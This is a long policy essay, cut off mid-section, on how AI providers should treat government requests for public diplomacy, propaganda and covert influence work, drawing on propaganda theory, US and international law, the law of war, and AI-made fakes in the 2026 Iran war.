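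A ban on helping governments persuade their own citizens is harder to get right. It is justified because a government has police and tax collectors, and its citizens can hold it to account only if they make up their own minds. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) warns that AI strengthens autocratic governments both at home and in their interference abroad. Even Yayboke rules out influence at home. But the ban would not protect foreign audiences, and without exemptions it would block health campaigns and evacuation notices. A sensible version would cover only advocacy for the government's record or its disputed policies. An assistant could then explain how to claim a new pension but not argue that the pension reform was right.

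But a newspaper columnist might ask for the same argument, and the assistant often couldn't tell her from a ministry's press officer. A provider could therefore enforce the domestic ban mainly against customers it has identified, such as those with government contracts. It could apply the ban on mass personal messaging to everyone, as OpenAI does for campaigns, and still let the assistant help the pensioner with her letter.

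## Can public diplomacy be told apart from propaganda?

An assistant that may explain a pension reform but not argue for it has to know where explaining ends. Position one raises a bigger version of this problem, since under it the assistant would help an ambassador write an article but refuse to write one under a made-up academic's name. Scholars have argued for a century about where public diplomacy ends and propaganda begins, and they still don't agree on what either term means. But together they have identified most of what an assistant should look for.

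### Propaganda as ordinary politics

In *Propaganda*, Bernays (1928) used the word for any organised effort to spread a belief or doctrine. Bernays, one of America's first public relations consultants, thought a modern society couldn't run without such efforts, because nobody has time to study every policy or chemically test every brand of soap, so people let others narrow the choice. He counted four of the eight important stories on one day's front page of the New York Times as propaganda, including a report on China that the State Department had released to explain its position.

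By this definition, public diplomacy is a kind of propaganda, and what matters is whether a campaign is good or bad. Bernays thought this depended on the merit of the cause and the accuracy of the information. An assistant can often check accuracy, but merit is a much less useful test because every government believes in its own cause, and an assistant that disagreed would have to judge border disputes and trade deals.

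Bernays also said that a good public relations adviser labels his material so that the editor knows who sent it. But the reader may never see that label. In one of his examples, velvet manufacturers openly backed a fashion service, whose representative in Paris persuaded designers to use velvet and arranged for titled women to wear it. American reporters then covered the new fashion as news. People in the trade could find out who was paying, but a woman who bought a velvet hat in New York probably didn't know.

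Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist, also thought modern politics depended on propaganda, but he was much gloomier about it. Marlin's *What Ethical Responses Do Ellulians Have for Combatting Unethical Propaganda?* quotes Ellul's view that a fact has no power until someone expresses it through symbols. Ellul also warned that a public roused by propaganda can no longer judge politics and can only follow its leaders. Honest campaigners therefore seem to need propaganda to be heard, but using it seems to damage their audience's judgment.

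Marlin, a Canadian philosopher, resists this conclusion. He points out that a simple image can be fair, such as the Occupy movement's contrast between the 1% and the 99%. If Ellul were right, a mass campaign could be harmful even if it were signed and truthful, which would support position three. But his argument would apply to protesters as much as to ministries, so it wouldn't justify an assistant refusing only governments.

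### What makes propaganda wrong

Marlin prefers a narrower definition, in which propaganda is organised communication that influences a large audience by bypassing people's informed, rational and reflective judgment. University of Illinois' *What is Propaganda?* gives his wording as "adequately informed", while Gary James Jason's review of Marlin's *Propaganda and the Ethics of Persuasion* has "fully informed". The difference matters because nobody is fully informed about a tariff or a vaccine, so the stricter wording would make almost every campaigner a propagandist. "Adequately" is more workable, though someone still has to decide how much information is adequate.

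Marlin thinks the main wrong is duping people. He describes campaign workers who phone a rival's supporters and insult them while pretending to be the rival's staff, and governments and companies that make promotional videos look like independent news reports. The audience would probably react very differently if it knew who was responsible. This account fits position one well because the deception doesn't depend on whether the sender is a friendly government.

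Stanley (2015), in *Propaganda Defined*, argues against two common assumptions that propaganda can be true and that the person spreading it can believe it. For example, a non-Muslim American politician who announces that "there are Muslims among us" is saying something true to frighten people. Stanley's evidence on sincerity comes from Victor Klemperer, a scholar of Jewish origin who lived through Nazi rule in Germany. A student who had lodged in Klemperer's home told him not to worry about the Nazis' attacks on Jews because they were only "for propaganda purposes", wrongly assuming that Hitler couldn't mean them.

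Stanley describes an older, "classical" sense of propaganda as the manipulation of people's rational will to close off debate. He objects to messages that stir up emotions far stronger than the evidence supports, but not to emotion itself, because fear and anger are often reasonable responses to the facts.

Stanley's own theory concentrates on a different kind, "undermining propaganda", which appeals to an ideal in support of a goal that damages that ideal (*Precis of How Propaganda Works*, 2016). The American South invoked freedom to defend a society built on slavery, and oil companies have set up "science" institutes to promote anti-science policies. A ministry that closed newspapers in the name of press freedom would also fit.

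But Stanley thinks some propaganda is good for democracy. *Shuffle Along*, a 1921 Broadway musical, drew white audiences with a title that promised familiar stereotypes, then showed them Black performers whose music and humanity didn't fit those stereotypes. An assistant applying his theory would have to work out which ideals a policy really serves, and Stanley accepts that accusations of propaganda will always be political. *Propaganda about Propaganda*, a critique of his book, agrees that propaganda can be true but argues that his definitions contradict each other and that his theory covers both too much and too little. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the theory as a rule, although Stanley meant it to explain how democracies deceive themselves.

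The philosopher Robert Noggle's 1996 account of manipulation is easier to apply. He starts from the standards people have for their own thinking, such as that beliefs should follow the evidence and fear should match the danger. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of those standards, as the manipulator understands them. An officer who frightens Filipinos about a vaccine he would happily take himself is therefore manipulating them, while a minister who is sincerely terrified of a harmless neighbouring country and says so is mistaken but not manipulative.

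Noggle's account depends on what the sender is thinking. Readers usually can't see this, but an assistant sometimes can, because people tell it what they want a text to achieve. The "No Bell" user explained that an article about Angola's president was meant to antagonise Donald Trump's team, which no reader of the article would have known.

### Public diplomacy and credibility

The term "public diplomacy" caught on partly as a way to avoid the word "propaganda". Edmund Gullion, a former American diplomat, gave it its modern meaning in 1965, when people used "propaganda" only for what the other side did. The historian Nicholas Cull told the Center on National Security that the practice is much older than the name. A government's label for its own campaign is therefore poor evidence of what the campaign is.

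Cull still thinks public diplomacy differs from propaganda. He divides public diplomacy into listening, advocacy, cultural diplomacy, exchanges and international broadcasting, and says listening matters most. According to a review from the University of Kent, he deliberately avoids a one-sentence definition. The boundary is unclear, though. For example, a report from the USC Center on Public Diplomacy covers psychological warfare in the same chapter as Cull's five elements.

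The best-known practical argument for keeping public diplomacy separate from propaganda is by Joseph Nye, the political scientist who coined "soft power" for a country's ability to attract others instead of coercing or paying them. Nye (2010), in *The New Public Diplomacy*, argues that public diplomacy fails to convince when it degenerates into propaganda, and can even reduce the soft power it is meant to build. A government has to understand the people it addresses, so communication must go both ways. Nye (2008) adds that public diplomacy needs credibility and a capacity for self-criticism.

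Exaggerated claims about Saddam Hussein's weapons may have won support at home for the Iraq War, but their later exposure badly damaged British and American credibility, according to The Globalist's *Public Diplomacy in the 21st Century*.

Nye's argument gives governments a good reason to be honest, but it doesn't give an AI company much of a rule. Deception damages a government's credibility only if someone exposes it. The Pentagon's vaccine campaign began in 2020, and the public learned of it four years later. An official who expects to leave the job before a campaign is exposed may not find the argument very persuasive.

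### Five tests

Five questions come out of these accounts:

- Does the audience know who is behind the message?
- Are the claims true, and does the sender believe them?
- Does the message give people reasons, or get round their judgment?
- Can the audience answer back?
- Is anyone accountable for the message?

None of them separates public diplomacy from propaganda by itself, and an assistant can learn much more about some of them than others from a request.

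#### Knowing the source

An assistant can easily recognise an invented identity if the user asks it to invent one. A request for a biography of a Norwegian academic who doesn't exist is suspicious unless the user is writing fiction. A user's instructions can also reveal that they are hiding who they are. The people promoting the International Burke Institute told ChatGPT to remove any sign in the language that they were Russian.

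A paid article rarely shows who sponsored it, so the assistant would have to ask who will publish it and who is paying, or suggest adding a line that discloses the sponsor. A press officer can answer these questions in seconds, but could also lie.

Disclosure is also a poor guide to accuracy. Radio Free Europe hid the CIA's role from its listeners for about two decades, yet it broadcast a great deal of accurate news to people whose own governments censored theirs. It was not always reliable, and during the Hungarian uprising of 1956 some of its programmes encouraged listeners to expect Western help that never came. But someone in Budapest who refused to listen to any station with a hidden sponsor would have lost a valuable source of news.

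Openly state-run broadcasters can be very inaccurate. In January 2016 Russian state television reported that migrants in Berlin had abducted and raped a 13-year-old girl. German police found that she had spent the night with a friend. The channel's ownership was no secret, but the story still led to protests in Germany. Marlin thinks that propaganda loses much of its force once people see through it, but viewers can't tell from a channel's name which of its stories are false.

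#### True claims and honest senders

An assistant can check claims about settled, public facts. It could have told a Pentagon contractor that the manufacturer denied using pork in its Covid-19 vaccine. But it may be unable to check claims that are new or based on secret information. No assistant could have checked the British government's 2002 dossier on Iraqi weapons, which relied on intelligence that the public couldn't see.

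An assistant usually cannot tell whether the sender believes a claim. The clear exceptions are requests to make something up, such as a quotation or a casualty figure, because the assistant then knows that the claim is false.

Stanley's examples show why accuracy and sincerity aren't enough to tell public diplomacy from propaganda. A politician who says "There are Muslims among us" may well be sincere, and the statement would pass a fact-check. The news stories that the Chinese "Data Center Bandwagon" accounts shared would also pass.

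#### Reasons and emotions

The assistant has an advantage here because it can read the draft. It can see whether the draft supports its claims with evidence and whether the fear it arouses matches the danger. Some fear is justified, as when a flood warning frightens people who live beside the river.

Much ordinary persuasion doesn't work through reasons. National anthems and photographs of hungry children contain no arguments, and few people would call them manipulative. Bernays suggested selling bacon by getting doctors to say publicly that it was wholesome, because he knew patients follow their doctors without weighing the evidence. Following a doctor's advice is usually sensible, and a health ministry relies on the same habit when it puts a doctor on a vaccination poster.

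Some attempts to bypass people's judgment look harmless. Bernays recalled that the British public in the First World War criticised "evacuation hospitals" for treating the wounded too hastily. The criticism stopped when the name changed to "evacuation posts", because nobody expected long treatment at a post. An assistant asked to suggest a clearer name for a field hospital would be unlikely to suspect manipulation, and the new name was arguably more accurate.

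A deceptive campaign can also give many reasons. The "No Bell" operation published long, argued articles under the name of a man who didn't exist. Hackenburg and colleagues attributed much of AI's persuasive advantage to the amount of information it supplies, so covert campaigns that use AI may well look more reasonable than older ones. A user's instructions are often better evidence than the draft. "Explain why the river is dangerous" and "make them too scared to ask questions" call for different responses, even if the paragraphs they produce look alike.

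#### Answering back

Nye's demand for two-way communication works poorly as a test if an assistant takes it literally. It would rule out an evacuation leaflet dropped from an aircraft, which may save lives but leaves no way to reply, and would allow a fake persona run by an AI agent, which can converse with its targets at length.

In public diplomacy, the audience has to be able to reach the real sender, and the sender has to leave room for critics. A single request usually won't show whether an embassy reads the messages it receives, but it may well show an attempt to silence people. For example, an assistant can recognise a request to write thousands of complaints about a dissident's posts, or to bury a journalist's replies under hundreds of comments. US Special Operations Command wanted software that could "suppress dissenting arguments", and a developer asked to build it would know that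 this feature was meant to silence people.

#### Accountability

An audience has some protection if it can complain to whoever sent a message, sue them, or vote them out. An assistant can check only whether the draft names a responsible person or office, not whether the country's courts work or whether ministers have lost their jobs for lying.

Foreign audiences get much less of this protection. An editor who could refuse the story would have protected Filipinos better than the cabinet secretary's order behind the Pentagon's vaccine campaign did.

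### Editorial independence

The BBC World Service puts editors between the government and the audience. Licence-fee payers and the British government both fund it. Under the BBC's charter and its agreement with the government, the foreign secretary agrees the service's objectives with the BBC and must approve the opening or closing of a language service. The BBC alone decides what goes into the programmes. Its editorial guidelines require accuracy and impartiality, and listeners can complain when a programme falls short.

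These rules address several of the tests at once. Listeners know who runs the station, and journalists can drop a false story or report one that embarrasses the government. In 1956 the BBC's overseas services reported British opposition to the invasion of Suez, which infuriated the government that funded them. Being willing to report such things makes a station more believable when it supports official policy.

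Governments have a self-interested reason to accept such rules. A commentary from Harvard's Belfer Center argues that even-handed government broadcasting improves American credibility in a way that propaganda never can. AidData's *Public Diplomacy and the Road to Reputational Security* concludes that international broadcasting works best "at arm's length" from the government. It also urges governments to improve the reality as well as the image.

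A government that can't edit a station's news can still limit its independence by deciding which languages to fund or whether to fund it at all. American law protects Voice of America's journalists from political interference, but in March 2025 the Trump administration put nearly all of VOA's staff on leave. A broadcaster can also be independent only on paper, so its record is better evidence of independence than its charter, particularly whether it has reported things its government wanted to keep quiet.

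An assistant can't tell from a request for help with a script how the newsroom is run. A BBC producer and a producer at a Russian state channel might both ask it to turn a report on German crime figures into a two-minute bulletin. The assistant can insist on accurate figures in both cases. Only the assistant's provider can investigate the newsroom, and it has a reason to do so mainly when a broadcaster wants a contract.

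### Eight requests

The table applies the tests and the three positions to eight requests. It assumes that the client is an elected government, that the provider has verified this, and that the audience is abroad except in the vaccination campaign. It uses the full form of position three, which bars assistants from helping with any state persuasion.

| Request | Tests it fails | Position one | Position two | Position three |
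|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion piece signed by an ambassador | None, if accurate | Help | Help | Refuse |
| Translation of a minister's speech | None, if the speech is accurate | Help | Help | Refuse if the speech is meant to persuade |
| Health ministry's signed vaccination campaign | None, if accurate | Help | Help | Refuse |
| Influencers paid without disclosure | Source, accountability | Refuse | Help if lawfully approved | Refuse |
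| Fake think tank | Source, honesty, answering back, accountability | Refuse | Help if lawfully approved | Refuse |
| Signed reply to a false rumour | None, if accurate | Help | Help | Refuse |
| Profile of an audience's fears | Perhaps reasons, depending on its use | Help unless the plan is deceptive | Help | Refuse |
| Software to manage many fake personas | Source, answering back, accountability | Refuse | Help if lawfully approved | Refuse |

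On these assumptions, the three positions disagree about every request, but they disagree considerably less if the assumptions change.

Position two works only for customers whose identity the provider has verified. Under this position, an assistant should therefore refuse requests for the hidden influencers, the fake think tank and the persona software on ordinary accounts, as it would under the other two positions. It should also refuse if a government wants to use any of them on its own citizens, since even Yayboke rules out influence at home.

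The narrower version of position three forbids personal targeting and domestic advocacy of a government's record or disputed policies, but allows most other signed communication. Under that version, all three positions agree on the open requests and would allow an assistant to help with the ambassador's article, the translated speech, the vaccination campaign and the reply to the rumour.

Three questions remain open: whether assistants should do covert work abroad for verified governments, whether they should stay out of state persuasion entirely, and what they should do about the profile of an audience's fears.

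The profile is the hardest of the eight because listening, which Cull puts at the heart of public diplomacy, can produce the same document as preparing to manipulate people. Suppose a flood agency learns that villagers won't leave their homes because they fear looters. It can promise police patrols, and more people will leave. A hostile intelligence service with the same profile could invent stories about looting to keep the villagers there, or to turn them against refugees.

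An assistant can look at whether the user wants to know what would ease people's fear or what would make it worse, since someone who wants to exploit the fear would ask the second question. The level of detail also matters. A summary of what farmers in a region worry about is ordinary research, but a list of named farmers with their debts and illnesses gives a government far more power over them. Marlin warns that records of online activity make such profiles easy to build. Supporters of the narrower position three would refuse to help tailor messages from that list, even if the government signed every message.

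Faithfully translating a minister's speech that contains a lie gives foreigners an accurate record of what the minister said, but it also spreads the lie to more people. Refusing would keep journalists from reading the speech, so it makes more sense for the assistant to translate it and tell the user which claim is false.

A reply to a rumour might be untrue, because governments sometimes deny things that happened. The assistant can't investigate, but it can limit the denial to what the official says she knows. "We did not send these emails" is safer than a confident guess about who did. Signing the denial matters because the authority will face consequences if it turns out to be false.

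Paid influencers may sincerely believe everything they say, just as the titled women in Bernays' velvet campaign may have loved their hats. The audience is still misled if it mistakes an advertisement for a personal choice, and some countries require disclosure by law. An assistant can recognise the problem in an email that offers a creator money and tells her not to mention the ministry, but not in a request for a one-minute script about Lisbon's beaches.

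Software for managing many accounts can also be innocent. An embassy might want a tool to schedule posts for accounts it runs under its own name in a dozen languages. A persona manager, by contrast, gives each account its own internet address and invented biography, and varies the writing style so that one operator sounds like fifty people. An embassy that posts openly doesn't need those features.

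### Wording for a policy

The words "propaganda" and "public diplomacy" are too contested to put in a usage policy, because customers would simply argue about which one applied to them. A workable rule would describe what customers may do and leave the labels out. It could read as follows:

> Any customer, including a government, may use this service to inform or persuade the public under its own name. No customer may use it to invent a person, outlet or organisation, or secretly control a real one, and present its messages as independent. Customers also may not use it to pay or direct anyone to influence the public while hiding the sponsor from the audience, or to make a few senders look like many. They may not use it to fabricate evidence, to state as fact something they know to be false, or to exploit people's fears or hardships to mislead them or frighten them far beyond what the evidence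 supports. They may not use it to silence critics through threats, false complaints or floods of messages, or to build, sell or run tools for any of these prohibited purposes. People may hide their own names for their safety if they speak for themselves and disclose any sponsor. Clearly labelled fiction and satire, and research that does not deceive the public, are also permitted.

Much of this overlaps with Anthropic's current rules. The explicit protection for pseudonyms is new. It would help the engineer in the occupied town but not exiles who hide their sponsor. The sponsorship clause mentions the audience because, as Bernays' velvet campaign showed, telling an editor doesn't mean readers will find out.

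The draft doesn't require that the audience be able to reply, since evacuation leaflets would fail that test, or that the sender be accountable, since an assistant can't check this. A provider could put both requirements into a government contract instead, for instance by requiring a named official to answer for each campaign. The draft makes no exception for war, so it would forbid forging a document to make enemy soldiers expect a raid in the wrong place. A provider that wanted to allow such deception would have to add an exemption.

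The rule would still allow accurate but slanted articles, and it would prohibit a true statement meant to frighten people only if the fear went far beyond what the evidence justified. Supporters of position one would have to accept this. Supporters of position two would add an exception that lets verified governments hide their role abroad with written approval from a senior official. To adopt position three in full, a provider would have to replace the opening sentence with a ban on persuasion by governments.

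The clause on fear would cause the most arguments among the people enforcing it. For example, a transport ministry might want a road safety film that ends with a child's coffin. The film would frighten parents more than a table of accident figures would, and sensible reviewers could disagree about whether it went too far.

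## What the law allows in peace and in war

A provider could refuse only what the law forbids, which would avoid arguments over cases such as coffins in road safety films. Legislatures and judges, rather than an AI company, would then decide how far a government may go. Position two depends on something like this rule, since it favors helping lawful governments with properly approved operations.

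Covert campaigns usually cross a border, and the law differs on each side. In peacetime, most of the relevant laws protect a country's own public and leave its government fairly free to deceive people in other countries. In war, the law does much more to protect people's lives and dignity than to prevent deception.

### American law protects Americans

The Smith-Mundt Act of 1948 authorised the State Department to tell people abroad about the United States. It is better known for a ban on showing Americans the same material, which Congress did not make explicit in the act until 1972, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Public Diplomacy*. In 1985 Congress also barred the use of public diplomacy funds to influence American opinion. Under a 1990 amendment, Americans who wanted to see the material had to wait twelve years and then ask the national Archivist for it.

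The internet made the ban on distribution impractical. Supporters of reform argued that officials were holding back legitimate messages to foreigners for fear that Americans would see them. Critics worried that the government would start selling its policies more aggressively at home. The 2012 reform, which became law in January 2013 as part of a defence bill, lifted the ban on distribution but kept the ban on influence.

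This change didn't legalise domestic propaganda, though people often claim it did. The U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* still bars the State Department and the government's broadcasting agency from spending money "to influence public opinion in the United States". Americans may see the material as long as they aren't its target. Guidance from USAGM (2019), as the broadcasting agency is now called, lets staff post on social media that Americans also read, but bars them from trying "to develop audiences within the United States". Two congressmen introduced *H.R. 5704* (2025) to repeal the reform, and the bill went to committee.

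The Smith-Mundt restrictions apply only to those two agencies, but other laws cover some of the rest of the government. A 1991 statute forbids any covert action intended to influence American political processes, public opinion, policies or media. The Pentagon has its own ban on unauthorised "publicity or propaganda" inside the country, and annual spending laws impose a similar ban on most agencies.

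The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, counts material as "covert propaganda" if an agency hides its own role in it. In 2005 it found that the Education Department broke the rule against such propaganda when it paid a commentator, Armstrong Williams, to praise an education law without his audience being told of the payment. The American government in effect applies position one to itself at home.

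Filipinos get no such protection. American officials have to approve covert messages abroad, but their approval doesn't make a message honest.

### Foreign agents and foreign interference

Countries also have laws against other governments' campaigns. The US Foreign Agents Registration Act, which Congress passed in 1938 largely in response to Nazi propaganda, requires disclosure instead of banning content. People who do political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign government generally have to register with the Justice Department. They also have to label the material they distribute with their client's name.

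The law originally called this material "political propaganda". A California state senator who wanted to show three Canadian films about nuclear war and acid rain objected to the label. The Supreme Court upheld its use in 1987, but Congress changed the term to "informational materials" in 1995.

An assistant can help users comply with this law. If an American publicist mentions that a foreign ministry is paying for an article, the assistant can suggest the label and point out that she may need to register. The law does little about operators who work entirely from abroad, like most of those in the takedown reports. Enforcement has also weakened. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to bring criminal charges only for conduct that resembled traditional espionage.

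Britain's National Security Act 2023 goes further by making it a crime, punishable by up to 14 years in prison, to use coercion or misrepresentation for a foreign power for purposes that include interfering in British politics. Misrepresentation can include misleading people about one's identity or purpose, or presenting true information in a misleading way. If the Chinese contractor's fake Americans had posed as Britons to interfere in British politics, their links to genuine news stories would not have been a defence.

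The British offence fits position one well, since it depends on conduct and covers friendly governments as well as hostile ones. But it applies only to interference by foreign powers, so it doesn't stop a British agency from creating fake personas in another country.

These differences make "lawful" a poor rule for an assistant that works across borders. If it means lawful where the sender is, a provider might have to help China's "cyber special operations", because Beijing can authorise them. If it means lawful where the audience lives, any government that jails its critics could veto such work, and the assistant couldn't help Voice of America broadcast into a country that bans it. If it means lawful in the provider's home country, an American company's rule would give Americans strong protection and everyone else very little.

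### Coercion, war propaganda and state lies

International law binds both the state that runs an influence operation and the state it targets. Its main rule on these operations forbids intervention in another state's affairs. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that intervention is unlawful when a state uses coercion over matters that another state may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy.

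Persuasion usually falls outside this rule because the audience can still say no. An embassy that praises a trade deal leaves the decision to the other country, and so does a fake academic who praises it. The rule is harder to apply to a message that gives voters the wrong polling date, since it can stop them from voting without changing their minds. Some lawyers would also count large-scale deception as coercion, arguing that people can't choose freely when badly misled. States haven't agreed on this. Van Benthem's *Information Operations under International Law* also covers sovereignty, human rights and states' duties to prevent harm, but courts have rarely applied any of these to propaganda.

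Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which most states have joined, requires them to prohibit by law "any propaganda for war" and any advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. The UN Human Rights Committee takes the war clause to cover propaganda for aggression, but not for self-defence. Nearly every government that goes to war claims to be defending itself, so an assistant would have to decide whether that claim is true before it could tell whether the clause covers the propaganda. The United States has refused to accept any duty under Article 20 that would restrict speech protected by its constitution.

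Experts on freedom of expression have been more direct about lies by states. In a joint declaration in March 2017, four of them, appointed by the United Nations and by regional bodies in Europe, the Americas and Africa, said that officials should not make, sponsor or spread statements that they know or should know to be false, or that show reckless disregard for verifiable information. They also warned against vague bans on "false news", which governments can use against journalists. The declaration would rule out the Pentagon's claims about pork in vaccines, but it isn't binding.

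### Ruses, perfidy and terror

The law of war explicitly allows some lying. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty (ICRC's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*), permits ruses, which are acts meant to mislead an enemy or make him act recklessly. It lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. A ruse must still comply with every other rule of the law of war.

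The same article forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. A soldier commits perfidy when he leads an enemy to believe that the law of war protects one of them from attack, and then betrays that trust. He might wave a white flag and then open fire, or pretend to be wounded or a civilian. If armies did this routinely, soldiers would start shooting people who were trying to surrender.

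Article 51 prohibits acts or threats of violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians. The words "primary purpose" matter because an honest air raid warning is also terrifying. Article 40 forbids threatening an enemy that there will be no survivors.

The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, as the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* points out, and Iran signed it but never ratified it. The treaty itself therefore bound none of the main parties to the 2026 war in Iran. Customary law binds them to similar rules, but the details differ. For instance, according to CCDCOE's *Perfidy and ruses of war*, the American military's manual suggests that faking protected status to capture an enemy may be lawful. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the Protocol.

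The law protects civilians from violence much better than from lies. Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha (2023) write in *Foghorns of war* as legal advisers to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war. They accept that this law has no rule protecting truth or democratic processes, and that an army may even urge civilians to oppose their own side. But they identify several kinds of message that the law forbids, some of which could be accurate.

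Armies may not publish material that exposes prisoners of war to public curiosity, which often rules out identifiable photographs, interrogation videos and private letters. They also may not threaten to kill or torture captured soldiers, or encourage their own troops or allied groups to break the law of war. In the *Nicaragua* case, the International Court of Justice applied the rule against encouraging violations to a CIA manual on psychological operations that had reached the contra rebels. Writing a manual far from the battlefield can therefore be part of a violation.

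Lawyers disagree about whether the law should be stricter. *Addressing the Gray Zone Between the Law of War and Information Operations* defends the traditional view that international law permits whatever it doesn't forbid, and proposes ways to reduce harm to civilians. A commentary in Just Security argues that lawyers should reconsider the assumption that disinformation in war is generally allowed unless it is perfidious. This argument has merit because the drafters of the 1977 rules had camouflage and false radio traffic in mind, and a fake video can now reach far more civilians than soldiers.

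### The Red Cross and harmful information

The ICRC judges information by the harm it may do to people rather than by whether it is true. Its *Harmful information* covers honest mistakes, deliberate lies, hate speech and facts spread to hurt people. A false alert about an attack can send a family towards the fighting, and a false story about a clinic can keep patients away or get its staff attacked.

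In *Why is the ICRC concerned by harmful information in war*, Rizk (2024) is particularly concerned about the distortion of facts that people rely on to find shelter or safety. The ICRC has published a framework to help aid agencies respond, and it talks confidentially to warring parties about the harm their messages do. In June 2026 the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2026) drafted a resolution that cites local volunteers' work, such as tracking rumours and building trust.

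An assistant that receives a wartime request can therefore ask where people will go if they believe the message, and who might get hurt. It can often answer from the text, without knowing which army is asking. This test is less useful when the harm is indirect. A fake victory video might prolong a war by months, but nobody could predict that from the script.

### AI messages in the war with Iran

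Both sides in the 2026 war have openly published messages that resemble internet jokes more than leaflets. The White House posted footage of real strikes mixed with clips from *Top Gun* and *Braveheart* and references to a Nintendo game, according to the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026). Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council told the institute that these videos used AI only occasionally. Iran's side relied on AI much more. The National's *Theatre of war* (2026) describes official Iranian accounts sharing AI-made Lego videos and cartoons that mocked Donald Trump.

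It isn't clear who made all of the Lego videos. IBTimes UK's *AI Pro-Trump Propaganda Is Generating Billions of Impressions* (2026) attributed a series of them to the Revayat-e Fath Institute, a media body linked to the Iranian state. In July, NEWSru.co.il's *Автором иранских пропагандистских видео в стиле LEGO оказался медбрат из США* (2026) relayed a New York Post report that a nurse in Milwaukee made the viral videos. Both could be right about different videos. But a provider applying an account rule against "Iranian state propaganda" would have treated very similar cartoons differently depending on which report it believed.

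Other material was plainly deceptive. The Tehran Times, an English-language newspaper linked to the Iranian state, posted AI-generated satellite images of an American radar in Qatar that an Iranian drone had supposedly destroyed. The post got almost a million views. During the 2025 war between Israel and Iran, the newspaper's X account had also posted an early viral AI fake about the destruction of Tel Aviv, according to EDMO's *The first AI war*. The Iranians behind the invented journalists also wrote about the 2026 war.

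Iran's opponents also spread fakes. The Carnegie Endowment reported that supporters of Israel shared synthetic videos of protests in Tehran in 2025 as evidence of growing dissent, but it did not tie those videos to the Israeli government. In November 2026, Trump posted an AI-generated video of American troops kneeling in prayer on a runway. *Trump drops ‘absolutely sickening’ AI troop video* (Willis, 2026) reports that fact-checkers had found the same clip on TikTok in April, so the president seems to have shared a fake that someone else made.

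Many fakes came from people without government backing. Ward (2026), in *How misinformation and AI deepfakes on social media are reshaping the Iran war*, found that some people posted false war footage for the advertising revenue. After fabricated clips spread, including one of a skyscraper exploding in Bahrain, X threatened to suspend revenue sharing for accounts that posted AI war footage without disclosing that it was AI-generated, according to a summary by the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026).

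The worst effect may have been to discredit real evidence. An American strike on a girls' school in Minab killed more than a hundred children, and AI-generated pictures then circulated alongside genuine ones. Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights group WITNESS told the Reuters Institute that Iranian opposition media and diaspora accounts dismissed verified images of the dead as AI-generated or recycled. They had no forensic evidence, only a feeling that the lighting was too good. Investigators confirmed the images were authentic, but by then the false accusation had spread widely.

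### Fake leaders in Ukraine

The best-known AI fakes of the war in Ukraine imitated the presidents of Ukraine and Russia. In March 2022 hackers put a video on a Ukrainian news site in which Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. The fake was crude, and Zelensky quickly posted a real video denying it. In June 2023 radio and television stations in Russian regions near the border broadcast a fake speech in which Vladimir Putin appeared to declare martial law, announce a general mobilisation and tell residents to evacuate deeper into Russia. The Kremlin blamed hackers. Nobody has publicly proved which government, if any, was behind either fake.

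Ukraine's foreign ministry has also used AI openly. In May 2024 it introduced Victoria Shi, an AI-generated spokeswoman who reads consular announcements that human officials write. The ministry disclosed that she wasn't real and added QR codes linking to the official text so viewers could spot imitations. Position one would allow her, because nobody is misled about the source.

### Five wartime requests

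Suppose an army at war opens an ordinary account and asks an assistant for five pieces of work. The table compares the law of war with Anthropic's and OpenAI's general content rules for each request. It omits OpenAI's approval requirement for national security uses.

| Request | Law of war | Anthropic's and OpenAI's content rules |
|---|---|---|
| Surrender leaflet | Lawful if the promise of safety is real | No specific bar if signed and accurate |
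| Evacuation warning | Lawful, and sometimes compulsory, if the danger is real | No specific bar if signed and accurate |
| False report of a troop movement | Usually a lawful ruse | Barred as deception |
| Fabricated enemy order | Lawful or perfidious, depending on the order | Barred as impersonation |
| Video of an invented atrocity | No general ban, but often unlawful in practice | Barred as disinformation |

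#### A surrender leaflet

An assistant can help with a leaflet that tells soldiers how to surrender and promises to treat them well. If the army plans to shoot them when they appear, the leaflet is part of a perfidious attack, but the assistant cannot tell that from the text. An unlawful threat is easier to catch because it is in the text. For example, "Surrender or we will take no prisoners" breaks the rule against denying quarter, even if the commander is bluffing.

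#### An evacuation warning

Article 57 of the Protocol requires armies to give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances don't permit it. An assistant that refused to translate a genuine warning would make it harder for an army to comply. If the warning lacks a place, a time or a safe route, the assistant should ask for it, since a vague evacuation order frightens people and leaves them unsure what to do.

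Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha point out that false air-raid alarms can be unlawful if they are designed to terrorise people or drive them out. The fake Putin speech, which included an order to evacuate, could well have been unlawful on these grounds if a warring party made it for either purpose. The Protocol also forbids moving civilians to shield military operations. An assistant usually can't tell whether a warning is genuine, but it can refuse when a user admits that no attack is coming.

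#### A false troop movement

The law of war permits ruses, such as a fake radio message that sends enemy troops to the wrong bridge. The message may also save lives, since fewer soldiers will be waiting at the right bridge. The law is stricter if civilians are likely to believe the message. The Lieber Institute's *Deepfake Technology in the Age of Information Warfare* explains that commanders must take constant care to spare civilians, which means considering how a fake might harm them and reducing that harm where feasible. For example, a false report on a public channel could send refugees down a road the army is about to use.

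Anthropic's ban on misleading information makes no exception for ruses of war. This seems too strict when a verified army wants to deceive enemy soldiers, but sensible for ordinary accounts. With an ordinary account, the assistant can't tell whether the user is an officer, or whether the message will go to an enemy headquarters or to a Telegram channel with a million civilian readers.

#### A fabricated enemy order

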